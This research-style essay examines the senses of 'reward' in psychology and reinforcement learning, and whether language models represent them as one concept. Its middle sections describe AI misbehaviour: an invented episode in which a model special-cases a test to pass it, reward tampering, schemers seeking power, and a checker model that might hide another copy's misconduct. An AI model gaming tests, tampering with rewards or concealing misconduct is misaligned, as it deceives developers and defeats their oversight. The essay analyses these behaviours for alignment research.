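Infoplease groups "approval" with "reinforcement", but approval is an attitude and reinforcement is something that can result from it. To approve of something is to think well of it, usually for a reason. A teacher can admire an essay and never mention it, or praise a poor essay out of kindness. Sincere approval can also be mistaken, as when a teacher admires an argument because they missed its flaw. Praise is an event, so it can reinforce a pupil's behaviour, but approval can't do that unless someone expresses it.

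The same distinction applies to the people who compare chatbot answers. Their choices are evidence of what they approve of, but a tired rater may click carelessly, and even careful raters may not know their own reasons. Berridge cites evidence that people who try to explain an emotional choice sometimes come up with a false explanation.

People can also use praise to tell somebody that they have done something good. A parent who praises a child for owning up to a broken window probably hopes the child will learn that honesty is right. A child who concludes instead that confessing is a good way to get praise has misunderstood.

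### Is reward a teaching signal or an aim?

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) proposes that reward signals in general are signs of something else. He asks what the reward function of RL corresponds to in people. It should be a teaching signal simple enough for inborn mechanisms to supply, and it should also be what a person ultimately tries to achieve. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) describes a similar pair of roles in machine learning, where reward defines the task and also provides "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it. Standard RL uses one number for both roles, but it is hard to find a single thing in people that fills both.

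Nativists identify reward with the signals that food, sex and injury trigger from birth. This meets the first demand, because the signals are simple and stable. But it implies that people pursue science or love only to get more of these signals. It also implies that the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that sets them off (wireheading). Most people regard such behaviour as a disorder, and they can sometimes resist it when they think about it.

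On the goal-based view, reward is achieving things people want for their own sake, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. This meets the second demand but has trouble with the first. People acquire many of these goals by learning, and learning already needs something to aim at, so the view cannot easily explain where the goals came from. It is also unclear how things as different as proving a theorem and tasting sugar could play the same part in learning.

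De Font-Reaulx separates the two roles by proposing that the mind aims at a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and uses reward signals as evidence of how much of it something has. He compares this to vision. Light on the retina helps the brain judge how far away a tree is, but the judgement is about the tree, not the retina. Similarly, a pleasant taste can raise a person's estimate of a doughnut's value, and reading that it contains 600 calories can lower the estimate without any new taste.

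In the mathematical version, a parameter θ, which the agent never observes, fixes the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of taking action a in state s and reaching state s′. The agent could keep a set of hypotheses about θ and update their probabilities as signals arrive, but ordinary prediction-error learning also works in simple settings if the signal is right on average. Suppose a meal has a basic value of 1, and the signal is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half. The agent's estimate will settle at 1. If basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, the estimate will settle at the wrong value.

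A simulation of how animals learn about food is consistent with this view. *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* treats the pleasure of a taste as a first estimate of the food's value, which slower signals from digestion later correct. The simulation is very simplified, but it shows how a brain could use pleasure this way.

One objection is that this is no longer RL. De Font-Reaulx replies that standard RL is a special case, in which the signal and the quantity it measures are the same. Turner's argument suggests a different objection. If the signal that trains an agent can differ from what the agent ends up pursuing, then what trained people and what they aim at would be separate questions. No single thing would have to meet both demands, and the puzzle would be much weaker.

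The proposal's answer to wireheading is also only partly convincing. De Font-Reaulx argues that a rational agent would not press the button, because it would give itself misleading evidence, and that people can discount such evidence as they discount an optical illusion. But many addicts know exactly where their urges come from and still have them. Berridge's distinction partly answers this objection, since addicts may discount the drug in their considered desires while still "wanting" it.

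The hardest question is what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx says it is whatever quantity in the mind regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and that nothing in the world has to match it. In his example, Kurt pursues holiness, and we can explain everything he does even if nothing is holy. This explains behaviour, but the answer to wireheading needs more, because a signal is misleading only if there is a fact for it to be wrong about. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether anything in the world makes an estimate of basic value accurate.

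## When do these meanings point to different things?

In people, a reward signal can differ from the good it indicates. A doughnut, for example, can taste good even though it is unhealthy. Training a language model involves a longer series of steps, and people call the results of several of them "reward". These results usually rise and fall together. Better code passes more tests, gets a higher score from the reward model and produces a larger number in the log. A model would mostly behave the same way whichever result it pursued, and the difference would show only when the results diverged.

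### One coding episode

The following episode is invented, and so are its numbers. A user asks a model for a function that counts the days between two dates. The developers grade each attempt with ten tests and a reward model, and combine the results:

R = (fraction of tests passed) + 0.2 × (reward-model score)

The model attempts the task several times. As in the earlier maths example, the algorithm compares each reward with those of the other attempts, but this version subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary:

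A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

The result, A, is the advantage, which replaces Ψ in the update rule. In this group the mean is 1.10 and the standard deviation is 0.20.

One is an honest attempt that miscounts whenever 29 February falls between the dates, so it fails the one test that covers this. Another has the same fault but special-cases that test, with an added line that checks for the test's dates and returns the expected answer.

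| Step | Honest solution | Special-cased solution | Sense of "reward" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 9 of 10 passed | 10 of 10 passed | Checker's result |
| Reward model | 2.0 | 1.8 | Reward-model score |
| Combined reward | 1.30 | 1.36 | Reward signal |
| Log entry | 1.30 | 1.36 | Stored copy of the reward signal |
| Advantage | 1.0 | 1.3 | Reinforcement signal |
| Change to the parameters | Makes this solution more likely | Makes this solution more likely, with a larger multiplier | Reinforcement in Skinner's sense, if the behaviour becomes more frequent |
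| Influence on the deployed model | Some | Slightly more | None in common use |

A user who saw both solutions would prefer the honest one because its fault is visible, whereas the special-cased function passes every test and then goes wrong on other dates. The reward model also scores the honest solution higher, but its score has too little weight to change the order. Special-casing gains 0.1 from the extra test and loses only 0.04 from the reward model (a weight of 0.2 times a score difference of 0.2). The developers would have to raise the reward model's weight above 0.5 to reverse the order.

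Some senses of "reward" are not steps in this chain. The reward function is the rule that computes the combined reward from the solution. The return here equals the combined reward, and the group mean of 1.10 is a rough estimate of the prompt's value. The user's approval has no effect on the update. Other people's approval affects it only through the reward model, which the developers trained on those people's choices before the episode began.

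### The number in the log

Training programs usually log the reward so that developers can follow progress. Suppose somebody opens the log after the update and changes the honest solution's reward from 1.30 to 5.00. The edit changes only the stored number, because the model's parameters were already updated using an advantage of 1.0.

Conversely, a bug could let the model overwrite the reward that the algorithm is about to use with a higher value, while the log still shows 1.30. The advantage would then rise, and the update would move the parameters further towards whatever the model did. Developers who read only the log would see nothing unusual.

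Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, compares tampering with reward to hacking an employer's payroll system to add a zero to one's salary. The comparison fits overwriting the reward used in training fairly well. Editing the log afterwards is more like altering a filed copy of last month's payslip, which doesn't change the employee's pay.

The claim that a model "wants a high reward number" is ambiguous, because there may be several such numbers. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, makes this point about models that value reward for its own sake. Depending on which part of the process they value, such models might tamper with sensor readings, manipulate the evaluations of people or reward models, or alter numbers in one database rather than another.

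### Which motives does a chain like this select?

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, use a similar chain to predict the motives of AI systems. Their main example in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* is also a coding agent whose reward adds tests passed to a reward-model score. In their causal graph, the agent's actions affect the tests and the reward-model score, which determine the reward. The reward leads to influence on the deployed model, which could bring about other outcomes, such as long-term power.

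"Cognitive patterns", which are computations inside the model that affect its actions, gain or lose influence. A pattern has a lot of influence if the model would act very differently without it. Purely as an illustration, Mallen and Shlegeris suggest measuring this by removing a pattern and calculating the KL divergence between the model's action probabilities with and without it. Training selects a pattern when it increases the pattern's influence.

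In this scheme, a motivation is a pattern that favours actions the model expects to lead to some result. We can see how well a motivation does in training by working out what a model with that motivation would do, then following the arrows from those actions to influence. In the invented episode, a model motivated only to write honest code produces the solution with an advantage of 1.0. A model motivated to pass every test, or to get a high reward, special-cases the last test and gets an advantage of 1.3.

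Suppose a model's goal is a high number in the log files. The log records the combined reward but doesn't affect the update. If the model can't edit the log, it can raise the number only by earning more reward. It will then special-case the test, and training will strengthen its goal as much as it would strengthen a goal of getting reward itself. If the model can edit the log, it may do that instead, and training then won't strengthen the goal. How much training strengthens this goal therefore depends on the model's abilities and on what it has access to. A model with this goal could behave exactly like a reward-seeker throughout training and stop only when it got permission to write to the log.

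Mallen and Shlegeris conclude from cases like this that training tends to select for seeking anything correlated with being selected, even if it doesn't cause selection. For example, if developers say nicer things about models that later have more influence, a model that wants compliments will usually gain influence too. But the correlation has to hold even when the model is trying to get what it wants. It would fail if the model found a way to get compliments that didn't increase its reward.

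On their graph, three kinds of motivation can do as well as possible in training. Fitness-seekers want influence on the deployed model, or something just before that influence in the chain, such as reward. Schemers want something that comes after it, such as long-term power, and seek influence as a means. Kludges are mixtures of narrower motives that together produce the behaviour with the highest reward, for example one motive for passing tests and another for writing code in a style the reward model scores highly. Which of these RL favours also depends on what the model was like beforehand and how hard developers train it.

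Mallen and Shlegeris say they are describing behaviour, and do not claim that a network has separate parts for beliefs and motives. Their graph can therefore show which things in the world a language model might be aiming at, but not which concept of reward it has. The simple version of their model also assumes that reward alone determines which patterns survive, but in practice developers test a language model before release and retrain it if they don't like the results.

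### Three fitness-seekers

In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen argues that anyone who takes reward-seeking seriously should take several related motives just as seriously. A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high score for the current episode. A return-on-the-action seeker wants a high return for the action it is taking now, and cares about other actions only if they affect that return. A deployment influence-seeker wants its present way of thinking to guide the deployed model, even if this means giving up reward.

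In the usual training of language models, all three would behave alike. With a single reward at the end and γ = 1, each token of the special-cased solution has a return of 1.36, the same as the reward for the episode, and a pattern gains influence by earning that reward. So all three would special-case the test, and developers who looked only at the code and its scores couldn't tell them apart.

A return-on-the-action seeker and a reward-on-the-episode seeker can behave differently when actions within an episode have different incentives. Mallen discusses MONA, a training method that can add an approval score to each action's return. Suppose an agent first writes a plan and then writes code, and an overseer adds 0.5 for a plan that is easy to check. An obscure plan gets no approval but would raise the final reward by 0.3. These numbers are invented. The return-on-the-action seeker writes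 the clear plan, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. The reward-on-the-episode seeker writes the obscure plan, because the approval isn't part of the final reward. Mallen finds return-seeking less plausible when each action is a single token, since a model can't do much new reasoning about the return for each token.

The definition of an episode also matters. Mallen defines it as the set of actions that share a reward, which need not match a conversation. If the developers ask the model to list any faults in the function it has just written, and reward the list separately, the list is its own episode. A reward-on-the-episode seeker would then report its own special-casing if honest reports scored well, because its goal no longer includes the reward for the code. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) considers a model that seeks reward for every running copy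 of itself. The post suggests that pretraining could encourage this goal, because people write about an AI system as one individual with one name. Such a model might hide the special-casing if admitting it would lower the rewards of other copies.

Mallen proposes "honest tests" to distinguish models that seek reward from models that seek influence. Developers truthfully offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless, or give it full control of its own training inside an isolated system. A model that seeks reward on the episode should take the reward, even if it knows that the developers will then retrain it. A model that seeks influence should refuse, because it would lose its place in the deployed model by accepting.

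One difficulty is that the model may not believe the offer. If developers train against the behaviour they see in these tests, they may only teach the model to distrust such offers. Mallen also imagines a model that sought reward throughout training and is then offered reward for something that would lead to its removal. It might naturally refuse. Until then, getting reward and staying in place had always required the same actions, so training gave the model no reason to settle on one as its goal. An honest test might therefore determine the model's goal as much as reveal it.

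A similar difference could appear when developers use one copy of a model to check another copy's work. A reward-seeking checker has a reason to report misconduct if accurate reports score well, but an influence-seeking checker may keep quiet because a report could lead developers to withdraw every copy of the model.

The algorithm can also separate reward from reinforcement. In the invented episode, suppose the model finds a way to sabotage the other attempts, so that the group mean falls from 1.10 to 0.90 while the standard deviation stays the same. The honest solution still has a reward of 1.30, but its advantage doubles from 1.0 to 2.0. The sabotage therefore helps a model that wants to do better than the other attempts, but not one that wants only a high reward. Many algorithms also limit how far an update can change an action's probability, often to about 20 per cent. Past that limit,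 a higher return brings no more influence, so a model that wanted return would still take risks for an extremely high one, but a model that wanted influence would not.

Training on the invented episode might make a model want to special-case tests, or it might leave the model wanting to do what the developers want but falsely believing that they want special-casing. Mallen and Shlegeris raise the second possibility in a footnote. Both models would write the same code at first, but if the developers convinced them that special-casing was unwanted, only the model with the false belief should stop.

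These cases are thought experiments. Mallen describes the three fitness-seekers as idealised extremes and expects real systems to have mixed motives. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) argues that the misbehaviour of current models increasingly resembles fitness-seeking, and gives examples such as writing expected test answers into code. But as in the invented episode, a model could do this because it wants any of several things in the chain, or because it has a narrow habit of making tests pass.

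### What does "reward hacking" describe?

Discussions of reward hacking often skip over this uncertainty. In *steve2152's Shortform*, Byrnes asked why people were calling cheating by OpenAI's o3 model "reward hacking". Their examples came from ordinary use, where there is normally no RL reward to hack. If o3 edited a customer's tests, the customer could complain that it had cheated, but not that it had got a high reward by cheating.

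Byrnes saw two possible explanations. The model might have cheated successfully during training and learned to do it again. Or it might never have cheated successfully during training, but training still made it pursue results ruthlessly, which led it to cheat elsewhere. Another commenter replied that Anthropic had traced special-casing by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reward hacking during RL. Byrnes became more sympathetic to the first explanation for o3, but still thought the term was wrong for the customer's case.

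Rauno Arike, another participant, suggested keeping "reward hacking" for training and using "specification gaming" when a model satisfies the letter of an instruction but not its purpose. Byrnes replied with the example of a customer who writes "Please debug this code. Don't cheat." If the model deletes the tests, it has disobeyed even the letter of the instruction. Arike agreed that some failures fit neither term. A third participant noted that many people use both terms for any unwanted behaviour that scores well on an evaluation, even if nobody uses the score for training.

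Turner made a related complaint in 2025 about the phrase "reward hacking", which suggests that a model wants the reward number. In nearly all the reported cases, the model finds an unintended way to pass the tests, which come earlier in the chain, for instance by writing the expected answers into its code. Many readers took such cases as evidence against his 2022 essay, which was about models that value the reward signal itself. Turner had drafted a post partly agreeing with them before he remembered that the essay had made a different claim.

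Whether an intervention counts as early or late can depend on where one draws the boundary of the reward function. Suppose an agent's task is to make a program run faster, and it changes the timer so that every run appears to take no time. If the timer only supplies a measurement to the reward function, this is like putting a picture in front of a camera, but if the timer is part of the reward function, the agent has tampered with the function itself.

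*Confusion around the term reward hacking* gives examples in which the training reward and the task in the prompt are clearly separate. A reward model might score the word "genuinely" too highly, so that training makes the language model overuse it, even though the model isn't cheating on any task it was given. In another example, a user asks for a haiku and says the grade will depend on syllables and the number of nature words. The model answers with lines of repeated words such as "tree" and "leaf". It has cheated on the stated task, though training may never have rewarded such a poem.

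The post argues that the two kinds of behaviour are nearly the same in a reward-seeking model. For such a model, getting a high training reward is itself a task, and flattering a reward model is a way of cheating on it. So calling every shortcut "reward hacking" assumes a motive that the shortcut doesn't establish. OpenAI tests for the motive by measuring how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what a grader prefers. This can show that the model cares about the grader's verdict, but the model might care about it for its own sake, because of the number recorded in the log, or because of its effect on the training update.

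## Does a language model form one concept of reward or several?

Most of the things people call "reward" follow an action and show that it went well, so a language model might represent them all the same way. Or it might represent them separately, as it presumably does with the bank of a river and the bank that lends money. It might also do some of both. The table gives the predictions of each hypothesis.

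| Hypothesis | Inside the network | Effect of strengthening one sense artificially | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single concept | The same representation responds to a training score, a tip and a word of praise | The other senses become stronger too | Points, money and praise have similar effects |
| Separate concepts | Different representations share little except the word | The other senses hardly change | The effects are unrelated |
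| Common core | One representation covers something good that follows an action, and others cover the details of each field | The other senses become somewhat stronger | The effects overlap but differ in detail |

The common-core hypothesis is hard to refute if any partial overlap counts in its favour, so the core needs a specific definition. "Something good that follows an action" is specific enough to test. A core with this meaning should respond more strongly to a dog getting a biscuit for sitting than to a dog finding one on the floor.

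### How a model represents a word with several senses

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, uses 768 numbers per vector. The token "reward" starts with the same vector in every sentence, and each layer then adjusts that vector using the surrounding text. After a few layers, the vector for "reward" in a notice about a missing cat differs from the one in a paper about robots.

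These models compute the vector for a word from only that word and the text before it. If a sentence begins "The reward was", the vector for "reward" can't reflect whether the next words are "fifty pounds" or "0.7". Researchers may have to look at later tokens to tell which sense the model is using.

Older systems gave each word a single fixed vector. In 2018, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues showed that the fixed vector of an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have had on their own:

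v(tie) ≈ a · v(clothing) + b · v(drawn match) + c · v(fastening)

The rarer senses had smaller weights but did not disappear, so a single vector for "reward" could contain both the textbook sense and the lost-cat sense without making them one concept.

Researchers now use a similar idea to take apart the vectors inside large models, which they call activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation x from a large stock of directions, or features:

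x ≈ x₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ... + f_M d_M

Here x₀ is a fixed starting point, each d is a feature's direction, and each f measures how strongly that feature is active. Training penalises the total activity, so most of the f values are zero for any given token. In an invented example, one autoencoder might rebuild the activation for "reward" in an RL paper from a machine-learning feature at strength 2.0 and a feature for good outcomes at strength 1.0. Another might rebuild the same activation from one feature that is active only for "reward" in RL papers.

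Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested whether such features separate the senses of a word. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, which has the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half. An autoencoder did well if its most active feature for the word was the same in both sentences when the meaning was the same, and different when the meaning differed.

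Some features did match a word's different senses. When "space" meant outer space, its top feature made the model more likely to produce words such as "flight" and "gravity". When "space" meant a gap, the top feature favoured "Layout" and "occupied". The results for "ball" were less convincing. In the sentence about a formal dance, the top feature favoured word endings such as "oons", as in "balloons", which is unrelated to dancing.

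Autoencoders with more features separated senses better, until they had about 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions. Separation also improved from about the sixth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers onward. But an autoencoder whose features fire at random also scores almost perfectly on separating different senses, because its top feature is hardly ever the same twice. It is harder to separate different senses while keeping the same feature for the same sense.

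This means that finding five features for "reward" would not establish that a model has five concepts of it. A small autoencoder may merge two senses of the word because it has too few features to represent both, and a large one may split a single sense into "reward in robotics papers" and "reward in papers about games". GPT-2 small is also much smaller than current models, so they may separate senses at a different layer.

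### How often does each sense occur?

How often each sense occurs in the training text probably affects how well a model learns it. This frequency can in principle be measured in open corpora, such as the training data for the Olmo models, because tools such as infini-gram can count an exact phrase across trillions of tokens. Someone could count "reward function" and "reward model" for the machine learning sense, "reward offered" for lost property, "reward points" for shops and "reward circuitry" for the brain.

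Phrase counts would miss sentences such as "she got her reward", so a researcher would also need to sort a random sample of uses by sense. A sample of 1,000 is enough for a rough answer. If 20 of them came from machine learning, the true share would probably be between about 1 and 3 per cent. It is unclear whether anyone has done this for "reward".

Counting the documents that connect the senses of "reward" may be more useful than counting how often each sense appears. Many introductions to RL explain the reward signal by describing a dog and a treat, and popular articles on dopamine sometimes mention RL. Training on such text can encourage a model to represent the senses together, whereas lost-cat notices, however numerous, do not because they use only one sense. Raw frequency can also mislead because developers often use more technical text in the later stages of pretraining, when it may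 have more influence than its share suggests.

### Reward-like quantities inside models

Several groups have looked for reward inside language models, but they usually start from the mathematics of RL rather than from the word "reward". One approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers from behaviour a reward function that would explain it. For example, if someone walks past three cafés to reach a fourth, we can infer that they value something about the fourth.

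Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, prove that a reward function of this kind is already latent in any language model trained to predict the next token. A standard formula from inverse RL shows how this is possible. Suppose an agent picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q), where Q(s, a) measures how good action a is in state s, including its later effects. The reward for the action is then

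r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′), where V(s′) = log Σ exp Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the actions available in the next state, s′. A language model picks tokens this way, from raw scores called logits, so we can treat the logits as Q. If a token's logit is 5.0, V after the token is 4.2, and γ is 1, then the token's reward is 0.8. Li and colleagues report that scoring answers with rewards recovered from a model worked better than asking a language model to act as judge, and could even outperform reward models trained for the purpose.

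The recovered function explains why writers chose the words they did. A model trained only on cookbooks would have one too, even if the books never mentioned reward. So the proof shows what can be calculated from a model's predictions, but it doesn't establish whether the model has any concept of reward.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe, a small network that reads a model's activations, to predict the value of a half-finished solution. They set the reward to 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so this value is the chance that the model will get the answer right. The probe could predict it from less than 1 per cent of the neurons, meaning individual numbers in the activation.

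These "value neurons" seemed to matter for reasoning. When Xu and colleagues set the top 1 per cent of them to zero in a single layer, accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 75.2 per cent to 20.3 per cent, averaged over the four layers they tried. Setting the same number of random neurons to zero left it at 74.6 per cent. In a test on one layer, setting the value neurons to zero hardly changed the model's recall of facts. They also found "dopamine neurons", which track changes in the chance of success from one paragraph to the next. One peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a logical mistake.

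The evidence supports a narrower claim than the names, which suggest something like an animal's reward system. A standard measure of a predictor is how often it ranks a random success above a random failure, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfection. Before the model began its answer, the value neurons averaged 0.67 on this measure, compared with 0.62 for the length of the question. Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary, partly because the neurons they removed may simply have unusually large activations. A neuron that tracks whether a maths problem is going well might also represent competence or difficulty rather than reward.

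Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey's *The Value Axis* (2026) is more revealing about how many concepts a model forms. They had a language model write 300 games in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They then fed the games to another model, Qwen3-8B. In the first paragraph the player wrote after discovering the criterion, they subtracted Qwen3-8B's average activation before the dash from its average activation after it. They call the resulting direction the value axis.

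The same direction was also useful on tasks very different from these games. On maths problems, activations along the direction dropped when the model was about to change its approach. On programming problems, they were higher for correct code than for the same code with its lines shuffled. Jiang and colleagues also steered the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations as it ran. Steering towards high value made the model backtrack less and write fewer comments in its code.

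They then trained 50 copies of the model to pick a favourite word from a list, using direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The favourite ranked highest on the value axis in 36 per cent of trials after training, up from 21 per cent before. When they asked some of these copies to use the favourite word in variable names, the copies wrote code with fewer comments, as if the word had made them more confident.

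Jiang and colleagues found a second direction in the same games, which they call the boundary axis, by comparing paragraphs written just before and just after the player's first +1. When the favourite word appeared in the user's list rather than in the model's answer, training raised it on the boundary axis but barely changed how often it came top on the value axis, from 19.3 to 20.2 per cent. Steering an option in the list upwards along the boundary axis made an untrained copy of the model choose it 44.1 per cent of the time instead of 37.7, but steering along the value axis did not make the model choose it more often.

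The study interprets the boundary axis as tracking how good something is, or how likely the user is to approve of it, and the value axis as tracking the model's confidence in its own answer. In these games a +1 means both that the attempt succeeded and that the user approves, yet the model appears to represent success and approval separately. That counts against the simplest version of the single-concept hypothesis. However, the study covers mainly one fairly small model, and it warns that other ways of constructing a value axis could give different results.

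The word "reward" need not activate either axis. When a model correctly and confidently explains why a robot received a reward of −10, it should be representing a low reward for the robot and a high chance that its own explanation is right. A probe for expected success would read high, while a probe for the reward under discussion would read low. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether sentences about dog biscuits, wages or reward functions move activations along either axis.

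Lu, Song and Wang (2025) give better evidence for a common core in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to support or oppose 175 statements about values, on questions such as whether abortion should be legal, and found the direction along which its activations varied most. Steering along this direction also changed how positive the model judged news headlines to be. The steering shifted the model's choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana".

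The direction turned out to be very general. Lu and colleagues compared it with a direction that separates true from false statements about the alphabet, such as whether "a" comes before "b", and the two directions' readings had a correlation of 0.995. They conclude that the model represents "good" and "true" along one axis. If so, the core is much broader than reward, since alphabetical order has nothing to do with reward. A simpler explanation might be that every task asked the model to accept or reject something, and the axis represents saying yes. Either way, researchers have to rule out this general axis before they can conclude that two senses of reward share a concept.

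### Do tips, scores and pleasure have the same effect?

If a model had one concept of reward, we might expect different kinds of reward in its prompt to affect it in similar ways. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) offered five models tips of a thousand or a trillion dollars for correct answers, and threatened them with a punch, a complaint to HR or being shut down. They tested each prompt 25 times on each of 198 doctoral-level science questions and 100 engineering questions. Neither tips nor threats made a meaningful difference overall.

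Accuracy on single questions sometimes rose or fell by more than 30 percentage points. Chance probably explains some of this. If the model gets a question right half the time, the difference in accuracy between two prompts has a standard error of about 14 points with 25 attempts per prompt, and there were thousands of such differences.

*Artificial Effort* (2026) also found no significant effect of promised money on accuracy. Its explanation is that a person can try harder for more pay, but a language model performs a fixed computation for each query and so always makes its maximum effort. This explanation is incomplete, because a model can write a longer or more careful answer. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models consistently wrote longer answers when told they would lose money, although the effects on quality were mixed and differed between models.

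Models may not care about money, and may work harder for something they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They asked seven models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and used the choices to rank the outcomes for each model. The rankings predicted 94 per cent of the choices that were not used to make them. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won.

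Judges who didn't know what the sponsor had promised preferred the piece written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt urged the model to do its best, its piece won 76.8 per cent of the time. So the models could write better when told to, which is evidence against the idea that they always make a maximum effort. They also wrote worse when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful. Those pieces won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with pieces from a prompt that named no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferring an outcome in a choice does not make it an incentive, although we would normally expect a person's reward to be both preferred and an incentive.

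Numerical scores can have large effects. When Song and colleagues put scored attempts into GPT-4.1's prompt, the model solved 90 per cent of the number puzzles within 50 rounds, compared with 49 per cent when it made independent attempts and a perfect checker picked the best. GPT-4.1 had scored the attempts itself.

Song and colleagues also studied how another model, Qwen3-32B, used scores on a writing task. They examined 2,048 attention heads, the parts of a network that bring in information from earlier tokens. In 597 of them, attention to a past answer was related to its score, compared with about 100 expected by chance. Some heads attended more to high-scoring answers and others to low-scoring ones. But good answers presumably got high scores, so some heads may respond to the writing rather than the score.

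The model could have a single concept of reward even though scores help it and tips don't, because the two give it different information. A list of scored attempts shows which approaches went well, while a tip gives no information about how to solve the problem. A person with a single concept of reward would also learn more from the scores. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) is consistent with this. It found that telling models they would be judged on an objective they already had made little difference, and it explains that incentives need to enter the actual scoring or decision rules. In their ablations, Song and colleagues removed or changed parts of the method but never replaced the label "Reward" with "Score" or "Temperature", so their results don't show how much the word itself contributes.

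A fairer comparison puts several kinds of reward into one decision. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, told nine models to maximise their points by choosing 1, 2 or 3, where each choice earned that many points. In one version, choosing 3 also brought a momentary feeling of pain. In the other, choosing 2 brought a feeling of pleasure, so a model had to give up one point to get it. The intensity of the pain or pleasure ranged from very slight to the most extreme imaginable.

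Some models responded more strongly to pain than to pleasure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose 3 when the pain was mild and switched once it became severe, but it never gave up a point for pleasure. GPT-4o switched for both on a scale from 1 to 10. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided pain at every intensity and mostly preferred points to pleasure. The models could still be weighing points, pleasure and pain on a single scale, since people often weigh losses more heavily than gains on a single scale. Training may also have taught these older models to be cautious about anything that resembles harm.

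Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, repeated the game with Gemma-2-9B-it and examined its activations. A simple probe separated the pain prompts from the pleasure prompts perfectly, even in the first layers. But they fitted and scored the probe on the same prompts, and word counts alone could separate many of them. They then steered the model along the direction from pain to pleasure. Before steering, the model's preference for option 2 over option 3 was about 78 per cent. The strongest steering in either direction moved this to about 90 or 42 per cent. At one layer the effect was reversed, and steering towards pleasure made 2 less likely. The direction has some influence on the choice, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model also uses it for points or praise.

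These experiments don't distinguish between the hypotheses, because they change much more than the kind of reward. A better design would keep the task and the numbers the same and change only the noun. A model could choose between options worth 2 and 3 points, then pounds, then marks from a teacher, then units of a training reward. If the model has a single concept of reward, it should switch away from the better option at roughly the same penalty each time, after researchers adjust for how much each unit is worth.

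### A test of transfer between senses

The clearest way to distinguish the hypotheses is to find a representation of reward in one sense and test whether it also works for the others. The experiment could begin with pairs of short passages for each of five senses: a training signal, approval, payment, an animal's treat and activity in the brain's reward system. In each pair, the same action earns the reward in one passage but not in the other. Half the passages should avoid the word "reward", so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting it.

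The researchers would train a probe on the passages about training signals and test it on new passages of every kind. Suppose it scored 0.95 on new passages about training signals, using the same measure as before. Scores near 0.95 on payment and approval would suggest a single concept, scores near 0.5 would suggest separate concepts, and scores around 0.75 would fit a common core. Training a probe on each of the five senses in turn would give a table of 25 scores. These might show that approval is close to payment and that both are far from the training signal.

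A probe could transfer well because it found the general yes-or-no direction that Lu and colleagues describe, or a direction for pleasant events of any kind, rather than a representation of reward. Passages about true statements and lucky finds would reveal this, because a representation of reward should respond less to them. Passages in which a character confidently predicts a poor reward would distinguish the reward in the story from the model's own expectation of success.

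Researchers also need steering, because a model may contain information that it doesn't use. They would add the direction found in passages about training signals to the model's activations while it chose between, say, a user's approval and a payment. If this changed the choices as much as adding a direction found in passages about approval or payment, that would be stronger evidence of a shared concept than any probe. The best direction for probing may not be the best one for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that whether two models agree on a concept can depend on whether researchers read it or change it. It found clearer gaps between the best probing and steering directions for truthfulness and sentiment than for the concept "unknown".

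Researchers could also remove the direction that transfers best and train new probes on what remains. If the model has a single concept of reward, the new probes should do badly even on the sense they were trained on. If the senses instead share a common core, the new probes should still work within a sense, by using details specific to its field, but no longer transfer to the others.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) applied the same removal procedure to a direction that predicted which tasks a model preferred. Probes trained after the removal still predicted preferences on similar tasks almost as well as before, but they failed on unfamiliar topics because they had learned incidental features of the training topics. A probe for approval that still works after the removal might likewise have learned to recognise classrooms. Each sense of "reward" would therefore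 need passages on many topics, with some topics kept back for testing.

Researchers could run the same test on open models before and after RL. RL might divide a common core that the base model already has, or bring separate concepts together. No published study appears to have run this transfer test on the senses of "reward". The closest may be a 2026 paper by Andy Han, David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov, which Jiang and colleagues describe as finding a "functional welfare axis" that RL recruits and that affects behaviour across tasks. Transfer between tasks doesn't establish transfer between senses, because a direction could make a model more confident in every puzzle it attempts and still have no connection with praise or money.

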